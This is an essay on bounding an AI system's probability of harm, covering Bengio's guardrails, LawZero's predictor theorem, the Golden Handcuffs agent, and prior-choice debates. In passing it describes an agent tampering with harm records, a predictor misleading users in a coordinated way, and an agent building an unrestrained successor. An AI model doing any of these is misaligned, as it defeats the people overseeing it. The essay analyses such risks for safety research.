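The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues bounds harm using cautious theories that remain plausible. Its prior must give the true theory some weight but needn't be accurate. In the simpler of their two settings, the observations are *i.i.d.* (independent draws from one unchanging distribution). The list of theories may be infinite but must be countable, and no two theories may make identical predictions.

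Let T be the true theory, D the data and h the probability of harm that a theory gives to a proposed action. The guardrail picks the theory C with the greatest value of P(C | D) × h(C), so that C is both plausible and pessimistic. With enough data, T has the highest posterior of all the theories. From then on,

P(T | D) × h(C) ≥ P(C | D) × h(C) ≥ P(T | D) × h(T).

The first step holds because T has the highest posterior, and the second because C was chosen to maximise the product. Dividing by P(T | D) gives h(C) ≥ h(T), so the probability of harm under the cautious theory is an upper bound on the true probability.

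Bengio and colleagues do not give a rate of convergence, so the theorem cannot be used to tell when there is enough data. They note only that the log odds in favour of the truth grow on average by a fixed amount per observation. Suppose the true harm rate is 0.001 per system-year and a rival theory puts it at 0.1, but the rival's description is 10 bits shorter. The true theory then needs about 73 system-years of data on average to become as probable as the rival.

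### The supermartingale step

Independence is also unrealistic for an AI agent, whose behaviour changes as it learns and changes the data it sees. The paper's second result drops that assumption. It starts from the quantity W = 1/P(T | D), which is large when the posterior of the truth is small. After a new observation x, Bayes' rule gives

new W = W × m(x) / p(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the true theory gave to x, and m(x) is the average over all theories, weighted by their posteriors. Since x really does come from the true theory, the expected value of the ratio is

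Σ p(x) × m(x) / p(x) = Σ m(x) ≤ 1.

So W does not increase on average, which makes it a *supermartingale*. It can still rise when the data happen to favour rivals of the true theory. Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits this by showing that the probability that a non-negative supermartingale ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. Setting k to 1/δ gives the central result that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior, however long the system runs.

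Bengio and colleagues first derive a weak bound from this by dividing the largest product of posterior and harm probability by δP(T). With 1,024 equally weighted theories and δ = 0.05, that means multiplying the product by 20,480. The result is often above 1, so it places no limit on the probability of harm.

### The candidate set

A stronger bound uses only a shortlist of theories. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and shortlists a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. The parameter α lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller value admits more theories. The bound is the highest probability of harm that any shortlisted theory gives to the action.

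Suppose four theories have posteriors of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and the probability that an action causes harm is 0.1%, 0.2%, 5% and 90% under each, respectively. The ordinary Bayesian average is about 1.5%.

| α | Theories admitted | Bound on harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | first | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | first two | 0.2% |
| 0.05 | first three | 5% |
| 0.005 | all four | 90% |

The supposedly cautious figure is below the average for the two larger values of α, and for the smallest value it comes from a theory that is almost certainly false.

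The guarantee applies only if α < δP(T). The supermartingale step shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the truth stays at or above δP(T), and therefore above α. The combined posterior in the admission rule can't exceed 1, so the truth is always admitted, and the maximum over the shortlist is at least as high as the true probability of harm.

| True theory | Prior weight | α must be below (δ = 0.05) |
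|---|---|---|
| One of 2 equally weighted theories | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| One of 1,024 equally weighted theories | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100 bits long, weight 2^(−100) | 7.9 × 10⁻³¹ | 3.9 × 10⁻³² |
| 1,000 bits long, weight 2^(−1000) | 9.3 × 10⁻³⁰² | 4.7 × 10⁻³⁰³ |

A theory of how an AI system affects the world would surely take more than a thousand bits, which is only 125 characters of plain text. But if the theories include every program, an α of 10⁻³⁰³ is already small enough to make the bound useless. Even when the true theory has nearly all the posterior probability, the shortlist still contains "the true theory, except that this action causes a catastrophe", as long as the exception takes fewer than about 1,004 bits to state. Such an exception can be written for almost any action, so the guardrail would block almost everything. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their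 open problems, and note that some simple theories may predict harm from harmless actions however much data there is.

The condition also makes the choice of language matter again. To set α, someone has to know the prior weight of the true theory, or at least a lower limit on it, without knowing which theory is true. If the true theory is 10 bits longer than the designers allowed for, their α is about a thousand times too large and the stated confidence no longer holds. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* summarises the requirement as "a sufficiently broad prior", but anyone putting a number on a certificate would have to specify how broad.

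### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a toy problem small enough for exact Bayesian calculation. An agent operating a machine repeatedly chooses among ten actions. Each action has ten features that are either on or off, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features count towards the reward. The agent gives equal prior weight to all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists. An action's reward is the number of its "on" features that count, plus random noise with a variance of 1. If the reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is the average, over many random set-ups, of the best action's expected reward, so the actions with the highest expected rewards tend to be the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 steps.

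A guardrail blocks any action whose estimated probability of explosion exceeds a cutoff. The researchers compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes:

- The i.i.d. guardrail uses the single theory C, although the data here are not i.i.d.
- The shortlist guardrail uses the candidate set, with various values of α.
- The averaging guardrail uses the ordinary Bayesian probability of harm.
- The "cheating" guardrail knows the true hidden list.

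The cheating guardrail almost eliminated deaths when the cutoff was low enough. At a cutoff of 10% the agent died often, as expected, since 25 actions with a 10% risk each would kill it about 93% of the time. The averaging guardrail prevented all deaths at low cutoffs, but at higher ones the agent often died and generally earned less than under the cheating guardrail.

The shortlist guardrail behaved very differently depending on α. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and deaths were common. The extra risk increased the agent's reward until early deaths reduced it by more than the risk added. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent seldom died and earned little reward, even at high cutoffs. At intermediate values of α, it performed much like simple averaging, sometimes with more deaths and less reward. The i.i.d. guardrail was about as conservative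 as the shortlist guardrail with a low α.

A further test measured how often the shortlist figure was at least as high as the true risk, with an agent that acted at random and with no blocking or deaths. The theorem guarantees this at least 1 − 1,024α of the time, which is about 90% for an α of 10⁻⁴ and zero once α reaches 1/1,024. For larger values of α, the actual frequency was well above this guarantee, but because of the less dangerous actions, where an underestimate matters least. For actions with a true risk of 50%, a large α usually gave too low a figure.

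The experiment is a fair check on the mathematics, and it shows that the useful settings of α can lie outside the range that the theorem covers. But the experimenters drew the hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior, so the experiment did not test how well the guardrails work with a poor prior.

### A truth with no weight, and a recorder that might fail

If the prior gives the true theory no weight, the guarantees no longer hold. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin and an agent that considers only two theories, for example that heads has a probability of 90% or 10%. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by nine, and each tail divides them by nine. Because the coin is fair, the agent keeps switching forever between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other. If heads meant harm, its estimate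 of the probability of harm would keep swinging between about 90% and 10% and never settle at the correct 50%, however much data it saw.

If a single false theory is closest to the truth overall, the posterior settles on it as i.i.d. data accumulate. A theory can fit everyday events very well and still be badly wrong about catastrophes, because very rare events contribute little to its overall fit.

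The paper also describes two theories that fit the data equally well. In one, the harm variable equals 1 when harm has occurred, and in the other, when someone has *recorded* harm. As long as the recording works, both make the same predictions, so their relative odds remain those set by the prior. An agent that believed the second theory could count tampering with the records as a way to avoid harm. Bengio and colleagues see no reason to expect the first theory to be the more probable one. With a small enough α, both stay on the shortlist, and if the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail could block the first attempt at it, which a guardrail based on a single averaged probability would not reliably do.

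### LawZero's guarantee is relative to its posterior

In the 2026 paper from LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, Bengio and colleagues instead ask whether training could produce a predictor that misleads its users in a coordinated way. They start with a prior over causal models of the world, and suggest using one that favours short descriptions. Conditioning this prior on a fixed set of data gives the posterior, P_n, which a neural network is trained to approximate.

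They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log odds of a specified harm by more than an agreed amount, compared with giving no predictions at all. Their main theorem is

probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

They define R by sorting randomly initialised predictors into bands with similar training loss and taking the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. They argue that R should be tiny because a serious harm would usually require many errors in the same direction. In their example, harm requires a chatbot's guardrail to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If each error has a 1% chance and the errors are independent, the probability of all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the figures are illustrative and that the theorem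 doesn't assume independence. They also expect C to be small, because training doesn't reward a predictor for the effects of its answers. Neither quantity can be computed directly in practice, so the theorem does not yet yield a number for a certificate.

Because the definition of "dangerous" relies on P_n, a predictor that copies P_n perfectly counts as safe even if P_n misses a hazard. The argument therefore also depends on an assumption the paper calls guardrail adequacy, which is that a system using P_n itself would stay within the agreed limit over its whole deployment. Checking each answer doesn't guarantee this, because many small, acceptable increases in risk can add up.

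The guarantee also concerns the change in risk rather than its absolute level. Suppose P_n gives a harm a yearly probability of one in a million without the system and two in a million with it. The log odds rise by about 0.69. The increase would be almost the same if P_n had understated both probabilities by a factor of a thousand. Showing that a system meets an absolute limit set by a licence, such as one catastrophe per million system-years, would therefore require further evidence that the probabilities themselves are right.

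Bengio and colleagues are open about how much they require of the prior. It must give every causal model positive weight, and at least one model must be correct. They argue that the second requirement is reasonable because programs and natural language of unlimited length can express every known scientific model. They also list a neutral prior and neutral data among the four ingredients of their safety case. Even their formal test of whether a predictor favours particular outcomes depends on the prior, because it checks that the predictor treats futures alike whenever the prior does. They acknowledge that this gives neutrality "only up to the evenness of the prior".

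They set aside the danger of an engineered prior but answer a related worry, that the posterior might favour a theory in which a malicious agent is behind the data. They reply that questioning the predictor about its explanations would reveal this, and that such a theory would predict the agent's harms and so make the guardrail stricter. This reply is plausible when the prior gives malicious agents too much weight. It doesn't help when the prior gives a real hazard too little weight, because the predicted harm is then too low to trigger the guardrail.

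Their case for neutrality makes this second problem harder to dismiss. They expect a broad prior to give little total probability to mechanisms that could sustain a difficult, harmful plan, since most mechanisms lack the necessary coordination. This supports their claim that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by chance. But if the world does contain such a mechanism, the same prior would initially assign it too little probability.

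### Golden Handcuffs: the weight enters through a logarithm

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, found a safety result that doesn't depend on how much prior weight the truth receives. Their agent is a variant of AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises its expected reward under a Solomonoff prior. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a disastrous reward of −M, where M is large. Once the agent has learned to expect good rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. A trusted mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below.

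The weight w of the true environment still affects how well the agent performs. The expected number of times it hands over control for safety is at most

M / (1 − γ) × ln(1/w),

where γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent values future rewards. The weight appears only inside a logarithm. If the true environment takes 2,000 bits to describe instead of 1,000, this limit doubles. In the harm bound of the earlier guardrail, the same change would require an α about 10³⁰¹ times smaller.

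The safety result does not depend on w. Let K be the length of the shortest program that recognises some event, such as a catastrophe, from the history of the agent's actions and observations. If M is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a constant, the agent never brings about that event before a mentor does. An earlier design by Cohen and Hutter had a safety bound that also depended on the complexity of the environment.

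This helps a designer, who cannot put an upper limit on the length of the true theory of the world but can put one on K by writing a program that recognises the catastrophe. Overestimating K only makes the agent more cautious. The choice of language still matters, since each extra bit doubles the required M and with it the limit on the number of handovers. The program must also be correct, and a short program that reliably detects serious harm to people from an agent's own observations may be very hard to write.

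The result has other drawbacks. The agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it also avoids simple achievements that its mentors have never managed. No computer can run the agent exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen say that experiments will have to show whether the balance between safety and performance can suit real tasks. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs. A regulator who wanted a probability of harm would still have to estimate how often the mentors cause harm.

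## The case against a single impersonal prior

Every rule so far has left the assessor something to choose, such as a list of outcomes, an average, a confidence level or a language for writing theories. Subjectivists think no rule can remove such choices, and that assessors should therefore acknowledge and defend the ones they make. Other critics object to requiring a single number, because they think weak evidence supports only a range of probabilities, which they represent with a credal set.

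### A prior that somebody has to defend

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti and the statistician Leonard Savage developed the modern subjectivist position in the mid-twentieth century. For de Finetti, a person's probability for a catastrophe is the price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if it happens. Savage derived probabilities from consistent preferences between actions. Under both accounts, there is no correct prior for the person to discover.

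De Finetti also rejected the idea that an unknown chance of harm must have a correct prior. Suppose an assessor considers an endless series of system-years and thinks their order makes no difference, so that harm in year 3 and none in year 8 is as probable as the reverse. De Finetti proved that the assessor's probabilities for the series must then be the same as if there were an unknown chance of harm with a prior over it. On this reading, the prior just summarises what the assessor expects to see, and a rule that sets it without consulting the assessor may produce expectations that nobody holds.

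Kadane (2006), in *Is “Objective Bayesian Analysis” objective, Bayesian, or wise?*, gives three reasons for what he calls the personal view. First, its argument about sure losses explains why probabilities should obey the usual laws. Second, once someone has stated a likelihood and a prior, the posterior follows without any further principle. Third, having to state a complete view pushes statisticians to study the subject they are working on. Kadane thinks objective Bayesians give up much of this. Their rules contradict each other, and Berger planned to settle the matter by publishing a list of recommended priors. Kadane asks whether the list rests on a principle or is "only the personal recommendations of a particular group of authors".

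Kadane's point about responsibility matters most for a safety certificate. People who admit that a model is personal have to persuade readers that its assumptions are reasonable, whereas people who claim objectivity pressure readers to agree without hearing the reasons. Assessor B, for example, would have to justify to the regulator the 5% for faulty designs, but nobody would have to defend that figure if B could say it came from a standard prior.

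### The 2006 exchange between Berger and Goldstein

In 2006 the journal *Bayesian Analysis* printed Berger's case for objective priors next to the British statistician Michael Goldstein's defence of the subjectivist approach, with comments from other statisticians. One of them, O'Hagan (2006), called objective Bayesian methods a "dangerous heresy" in *Science, subjectivity and software*, and added that the language was deliberately dramatic. Fienberg, in *Does it make sense to be an "objective Bayesian"?*, called the search for the objective prior fruitless and pointed out that the likelihood is subjective too. Kass (2006), in *Kinds of Bayesians*, thought that Berger and Goldstein would very likely reach similar conclusions from the same data. That is plausible for most data that statisticians see, but they have much more room to disagree when the record contains no failures.

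In his reply, *Subjectivity and objectivity in Bayesian statistics*, Goldstein (2006) objects mainly to the word "objective". He considers a judgement objective if the evidence for it would compel any rational person to accept it. If the data are so strong that every reasonable prior leads to roughly the same conclusion, he doesn't mind calling that conclusion objective. Objective Bayesians, however, use the word for a style of analysis, and their clients naturally assume that it describes the results. Goldstein compares this to advertising a money-back guarantee to impress customers, with no intention of paying refunds. He prefers the name "formal Bayes" for their approach.

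The two-hypothesis example had no objective answer by Goldstein's test after 20 harm-free years, because assessors A and B disagreed about whether to grant the licence. After 50 such years both would grant it, so the conclusion would be objective, at least for those two. Until the data are that strong, Goldstein sees nothing special about the answer any particular default prior gives.

Goldstein also doubts some participants' claim that regulators care mainly about long-run performance. Suppose a careful analysis finds that a drug could be very dangerous because very similar drugs had bad effects, but the drug passes a standard test that ignores those other drugs. He doubts that a regulator would license it on the grounds that other decisions would balance out the mistake. An AI regulator who knew of serious faults in very similar systems would be in the same position.

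Berger replies that science benefits from keeping opinions apart from what the data show. If the question is whether Harry has extrasensory perception, people can disagree about the prior and still agree on how strongly the experiment favours one answer over the other. The *Bayes factor*, the ratio of the two likelihoods, measures that strength. Berger concedes that the separation is sometimes incomplete, because the Bayes factor can depend on priors for other parameters.

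Berger replies to Kadane that subjectivists rarely make the case for their priors. Eliciting expert opinion properly takes so much discussion that a paper can hardly ever report it, and most subjective studies explain their priors only briefly, so readers have to trust the analyst. Some self-described subjectivists also use vague priors that specialists know to be terrible, and use the label to deflect criticism. In Berger's own work on computer models, the unknowns that needed objective priors outnumbered those with elicited priors by about 15 to 1.

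Berger also doubts that subjective analysis is coherent in practice. In his example, an analyst has three hours with an expert to set priors for a model's five parameters. The prior for any one parameter will almost certainly differ from the one they would have chosen if they had spent all three hours on it. Berger is still close to the subjectivists in some ways. He likes Kadane's suggested name "interpersonal Bayes", describes himself as a complete subjective Bayesian about the philosophy of reasoning, and expects decisions to need more subjective input than scientific inference does.

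Berger's complaint about undisclosed reasoning is fair, but a regulator can fix much of the problem by requiring the developer to disclose its reasoning. His argument for separating data from opinion helps less with catastrophes. The record in the running case barely distinguishes a service at its limit from one a thousand times worse, so a report that gave only the Bayes factor would leave almost the whole question open. Berger would still find a default answer useful as a statement of what someone with minimal prior information could learn from the data. But when the data contain so little information, most of that answer comes from the default prior, as Goldstein argues.

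### Why one number may be too precise

Goldstein's most careful kind of analysis already includes the range of opinion among experts. Defenders of credal sets think that even one person's evidence may justify only a range of probabilities.

*The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, a tutorial by Bernard (2006), illustrates how a single probability leaves out the amount of evidence behind it. Under a standard symmetric prior for drawing a marble that is either red or some other colour, the probability that the next marble is red is one half both before any draws and after 100 red marbles and 100 others. A Bayesian can reply that the two states still differ, because a few more draws would move the first probability much further than the second. But a certificate that printed only the probability would look the same in both states.

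The statistician Peter Walley, who did much to develop the theory of credal sets, proposed two principles for someone who knows nothing about the marbles. Under the *symmetry principle*, swapping the names of the colours should not change the probabilities. Under the *embedding principle*, the probability of red should not depend on how finely the assessor divides the other colours. No single prior can satisfy both, because symmetry would require it to follow the principle of indifference and give every listed colour the same probability, so the probability of red would depend on how many colours are listed.

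A range can satisfy both principles if it runs from 0 to 1. *Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry* (2008) proves that this *vacuous* model is the only coherent one if beliefs must respect every transformation of the possibilities, not only swaps.

However, *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) points out that the vacuous model can't learn. The set of all priors includes one that assigns probability 1 to a 40% chance of harm, and no finite record of safe outcomes will change it. Walley's solution was to exclude such priors while keeping the full range from 0 to 1 for the probability of the next outcome.

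### The imprecise Dirichlet model

Walley published his solution, the *imprecise Dirichlet model*, in 1996. A Dirichlet prior works like a stock of imaginary observations added to the real ones. The model fixes the size of the stock, s, and includes every way of dividing it among the outcomes. If harm gets a share t of the stock and has occurred a times in n trials, the expected probability of harm is

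(a + st) / (n + s).

The share t can be anything between 0 and 1, so the probability of harm lies between a/(n + s) and (a + s)/(n + s). If no harms have been observed, the range is from 0 to s/(n + s).

The table applies this to the running case, treating each system-year as one trial. It gives only the upper end of the range because the lower end is zero in every cell.

| Harm-free system-years | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 10 |
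|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 1.96% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.20% | 0.99% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0002% | 0.001% |

After 100 years the model gives a probability of harm between 0 and about 1% with s = 1, or between 0 and about 2% with s = 2. Bringing the upper end down to the limit of 10⁻⁶ would take about one million harm-free system-years with s = 1, and about two million with s = 2.

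The number of outcomes doesn't appear in the formula, so dividing "harm" into 999 kinds, which raised the Jeffreys figure to 33% in the earlier example, doesn't change the range. The set with s = 1 includes the repaired prior of Berger and colleagues, whose answer for 1,000 safe tasks could vary by a factor of a thousand depending on the list of outcomes. The imprecise model gives 0 to 0.10% for every list, so its range shows the spread that an assessor could otherwise exploit by changing the list.

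But someone has to choose s. Bernard explains that with s close to zero, the model learns too quickly, reaching near certainty after a single observation, while an unlimited s brings back the vacuous model that never learns. One way to choose is to cover the priors that objective Bayesians have recommended, which for two outcomes include the Jeffreys prior (s = 1) and the constant prior (s = 2).

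Engineers have found that other values of s can be reasonable too. In *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013) consider a system with four redundant components. Of 36 recorded failures, 35 involved one component and one involved two. They estimate the fraction of failures that would disable all four. Three single priors give about 0.1%, 1.3% and 2.5%, a variation they call "somewhat alarming". They replace the single prior with a set of priors and find values of s from 1 to 10 reasonable. If the analyst had no other information, the upper end of the range would be 2.7% with s = 1 and 22% with s = 10, so the choice of s can matter more than the choice between the three single priors.

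An assessor with some information can narrow the range by limiting the shares as well as s. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018) uses such sets of priors for underwater robots, partly because the range can widen when the data contradict the prior beliefs. Suppose engineers believe that a minor fault occurs on 1% to 2% of tasks, and give that belief as much weight as 10 to 100 observed tasks. If they then see 3 faults in 200 tasks, the range narrows to 1.3% to 1.7%. If they see 40, it widens to 13.7% to 19.1%, a sign that something was wrong with the belief. A record without catastrophes provides no such sign against a belief that catastrophes are rare, because that belief predicts such a record.

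*Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* is mainly about a more serious weakness of the model. The model learns from outcomes that people observe directly, but it can stop learning altogether if the observations might be wrong. Suppose incident reports miss one harm in a million. The set contains priors arbitrarily close to certainty that every system-year causes harm. If reports were perfect, one safe year would refute that near certainty. With imperfect reports, a safe record would be extremely improbable but still possible if every system-year caused harm, and for any finite record the set contains a prior extreme enough to outweigh it. The upper end of the probability range therefore stays at 100% however long the record grows. An assessor can avoid this by excluding the most extreme priors, but must then judge where to draw the line.

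### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers who assess safety-critical software restrict the set of priors by writing down the few beliefs about the failure rate that they can justify. They then consider every prior compatible with those beliefs and report the most pessimistic result. This method is called *conservative Bayesian inference*, and its early applications included protection systems for nuclear plants.

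Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, avoid complete priors because an assessor who has to supply a whole distribution will usually pick a convenient formula, which adds assumptions that no evidence supports. These assumptions may do no harm when there are plenty of failures to learn from, but with few or none the conclusion depends heavily on them. An assessor can more easily justify a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. The assessor could start from the fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks and later proved free of safety faults, then adjust it for simulation results and for doubts about the data.

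Suppose the assessor in the running case is 90% confident, before seeing the record, that λ is at most 10⁻⁶, but has no view on how the probability is spread on either side of that value. Two questions about this service then get very different answers.

The regulator may ask how confident the assessor should be, given the record, that the service meets the same limit of 10⁻⁶. The worst prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at 10⁻⁶ and the other 10% just above it. Any failure-free record is almost equally likely at both rates, so it barely changes their relative probabilities. The worst-case confidence stays at 90% even after a million years without a failure. For a stricter limit such as 10⁻⁷ it is zero, because the whole 90% might be at 10⁻⁶.

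Or the regulator may ask about a weaker limit of 10⁻³. The worst prior now puts 90% at 10⁻⁶ and 10% just above 10⁻³. After 1,000 failure-free system-years, the posterior confidence is

0.9 × e^(−0.001) / [0.9 × e^(−0.001) + 0.1 × e^(−1)] ≈ 0.96.

The record raises the worst-case confidence from 90% to about 96% because a service with a rate of 10⁻³ would have had only a 37% chance of producing it.

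The last column of the table answers a third question, about the highest expected harm rate that the same partial belief allows.

| Failure-free system-years | Worst-case confidence in 10⁻⁶ | Worst-case confidence in 10⁻³ | Worst-case expected harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | no upper limit |
| 100 | 90% | 90.9% | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 | 90% | 96.1% | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10,000 | 90% | over 99.99% | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ |

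For this third question, the worst place for the remaining 10% is instead a rate close to one harm in the length of the record, or about one a century after 100 years without harm. A very low rate would add little to the expected harm, and the safe record would rule out a very high one.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that this kind of conservatism depends on the question. A developer who has found one pessimistic prior therefore can't use it for everything. For example, if the assessor used the worst prior for the 10⁻³ limit to calculate the expected harm rate after 100 years, the result would be about 9 × 10⁻⁵, less than a quarter of the true worst case.

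### Road tests and software demands

In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues applied the method to fatal crashes. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. The researchers calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive without a fatality before an assessor could be 95% confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A standard non-Bayesian calculation requires 275 million miles. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the vehicles are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million, even with the worst prior compatible with that belief. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million.

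A method designed to be cautious can require a quarter of the usual testing if the assessor starts with a strong enough belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this belief might come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the vehicle, which engineers can verify by conventional means. They say that nobody has found a way to support a belief strong enough for the safety levels now wanted.

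The conservative method loses its advantage after a death. In an example with one fatality and a stricter target of about 4 per billion miles, it requires 3.9 billion miles, against 0.95 billion with the Jeffreys prior. The worst prior puts the favourable 90% of its probability at the lowest rate that the assessor considers possible, one fatality in 10¹⁵ miles, because a fatality is strong evidence against such a low rate. That minimum represents unavoidable hardware failures, like a burst tyre on a motorway. If the assessor allowed rates all the way down to zero, the worst-case confidence after a single fatality would be zero however far the vehicles drove.

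Salako and Muhammad find the same effect in software that runs on demand, and defend it. They argue that if the worst case is zero, the assessor's stated beliefs are too weak to exclude it. Their theorem covers an assessor who assigns a probability to each of several ranges of failure probability. The worst prior then puts all the probability for each range at a single point.

One of their comparisons shows how much an ordinary prior can add to the evidence. With a constant prior over the failure probability, 4,602 demands without failure are enough for a 99% probability that the next 46 will also succeed. They then keep only how much probability that prior gives to failure probabilities below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. The worst prior that matches those three values requires 46,861 demands without failure for the same confidence. About nine tenths of those demands are needed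 only because the assessor no longer assumes how the probability is spread within each range. As the assessor uses finer ranges, the conservative answer approaches the ordinary one.

Nobody would seriously believe the worst-case priors, such as one on which an AI service's harm rate must be either exactly 10⁻⁶ or just over 10⁻³. Salako and Muhammad agree that these priors don't describe what the assessor believes, and say that the assessor's beliefs are expressed in the constraints. This is a good answer for someone checking whether a claim holds in the worst case, but it means the resulting figure is not the assessor's probability of harm.

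### Where the opinion goes

Both methods reduce the opinion in the calculation but move some of it into the constraints. In the imprecise Dirichlet model, the opinion is in the choice of s, and in conservative Bayesian inference it is in the initial 90% and the rate attached to it. An assessor who started at 50% would have a worst-case confidence in the 10⁻³ limit of only 73% after 1,000 failure-free years, compared with 96% for the first assessor. The two would disagree about the licence for much the same reason as assessors A and B.

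The remaining opinions are at least easier to examine. A regulator can ask what supports the 90% and get an answer about comparable systems, whereas few people could say why a distribution should have one shape rather than another between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶. This gives Kadane most of what he wanted, since the developer has to defend a short list of claims. But finding out what fraction of comparable AI services have catastrophe rates below 10⁻⁶ would require knowing those rates, and no one has watched any of the services for a million system-years. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that the partial beliefs will strongly influence the result when requirements are extremely strict, and that assessors still need to identify situations that justify such beliefs.

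Neither method protects against a bad likelihood, since both assume independent trials and a constant rate. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work with conservative priors in which small departures from independence had a significant effect. Fienberg's remark about the subjectivity of the likelihood therefore applies to credal sets as much as to single priors.

The width of the ranges is also a practical problem. Berger finds the theoretical arguments for sets of priors compelling, but says statisticians seldom use such sets because the ones that are easy to work with give intervals too wide to be useful. Removing the unreasonable priors from these sets makes the computation much harder. In the running case, after 100 failure-free years, the imprecise Dirichlet model gives a range from 0 to 1% or 2%, and the partial belief gives an expected harm rate from 0 to 3.9 × 10⁻⁴. All of these ranges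 include the limit of 10⁻⁶, so the regulator can't use any of them to decide whether to license the service.

A regulator who has only a range of probabilities of harm needs a further rule to decide whether to grant a licence. The obvious rule is to act on the upper end of the range, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. This works well when refusing a licence does little harm. It works less well for autonomous vehicles, because refusing a licence leaves human drivers on the road, and they kill people at a known rate. Acting on the upper end also turns the range back into a single number. In the imprecise Dirichlet model, that number is the probability of harm when all the imaginary prior observations are counted as harmful.

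Even so, a wide range shows the regulator that the record hasn't settled the question, which a single figure would hide. Ranges can also feed into larger calculations. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) carries lower and upper failure rates through a model of an underwater repair mission to obtain a range for the probability that the mission succeeds. If both ends of such a range fall on the same side of a limit, the choice of prior within the set doesn't affect the decision. For a less serious harm with a limit of 10⁻³ a year, the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2 puts the whole range below the limit after about 2,000 harm-free system-years, which a thousand copies of a service could accumulate in two years.

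## Does the number depend on how the possibilities are described?

The imprecise Dirichlet model gives the same range of probabilities however an assessor divides up the outcomes. Rules that select a single prior rarely have this property. Jeffreys's rule gives consistent results when the parameter is changed, but not when the list of classes is made longer. A description-length prior changes with the language people use to write their theories. Both problems are versions of an old one with the principle of indifference, which philosophers usually discuss using a puzzle in geometry.

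### Bertrand's chord

In the 1880s the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. A chord is a straight line between two points on the circle. The principle of indifference gives at least three answers.

| What the assessor spreads evenly | When the chord is longer than the side | Probability |
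|---|---|---|
| One end of the chord around the circumference, with the other end fixed | The free end lands on the opposite third of the circumference | 1/3 |
| The chord's distance from the centre | The distance is less than half the radius | 1/2 |
| The chord's midpoint over the area of the circle | The midpoint lands inside a circle of half the radius | 1/4 |

Bertrand concluded that the question was ill-posed. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) takes the principle to require only that rotating the circle make no difference, and proves that every answer from 0 to 1 is then consistent with the principle.

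Bertrand blamed the paradox on the infinite number of chords, but *A Discretization of Bertrand's Paradox* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that it disappears in finite cases. The paper replaces the circle's infinitely many chords with finite sets of chords, makes every chord in a set equally probable, and aims to produce the same sense of paradox. Instead of choosing which quantity to spread evenly, one chooses which finite set to use. Finite cases matter because Williamson has suggested that infinite sets are only a tool for reasoning about a large but finite world.

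The mathematician Richard von Mises introduced a second puzzle, one without geometry, in 1928. In one version, a liquid contains only wine and water, and the ratio of wine to water is between 1/3 and 3. The probability that this ratio is at most 2 is 5/8 if the assessor spreads belief evenly over the ratio of wine to water, 15/16 if over the ratio of water to wine, and 5/6 if over the fraction of the liquid that is wine.

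### A harm rate between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹

A harm rate is more like the wine and water example than the chord example, because an assessor can take its reciprocal to get the mean time between harms. Suppose the limit is again 10⁻⁶, and an assessor knows only that an AI service's harm rate is between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹ per system-year.

| What the assessor spreads evenly | Probability that the rate is below 10⁻⁶ | Expected harms per system-year |
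|---|---|---|
| The rate | 0.00001 | 0.05 |
| The logarithm of the rate | 0.375 | 0.005 |
| The mean time between harms | 0.999 | 0.00000002 |

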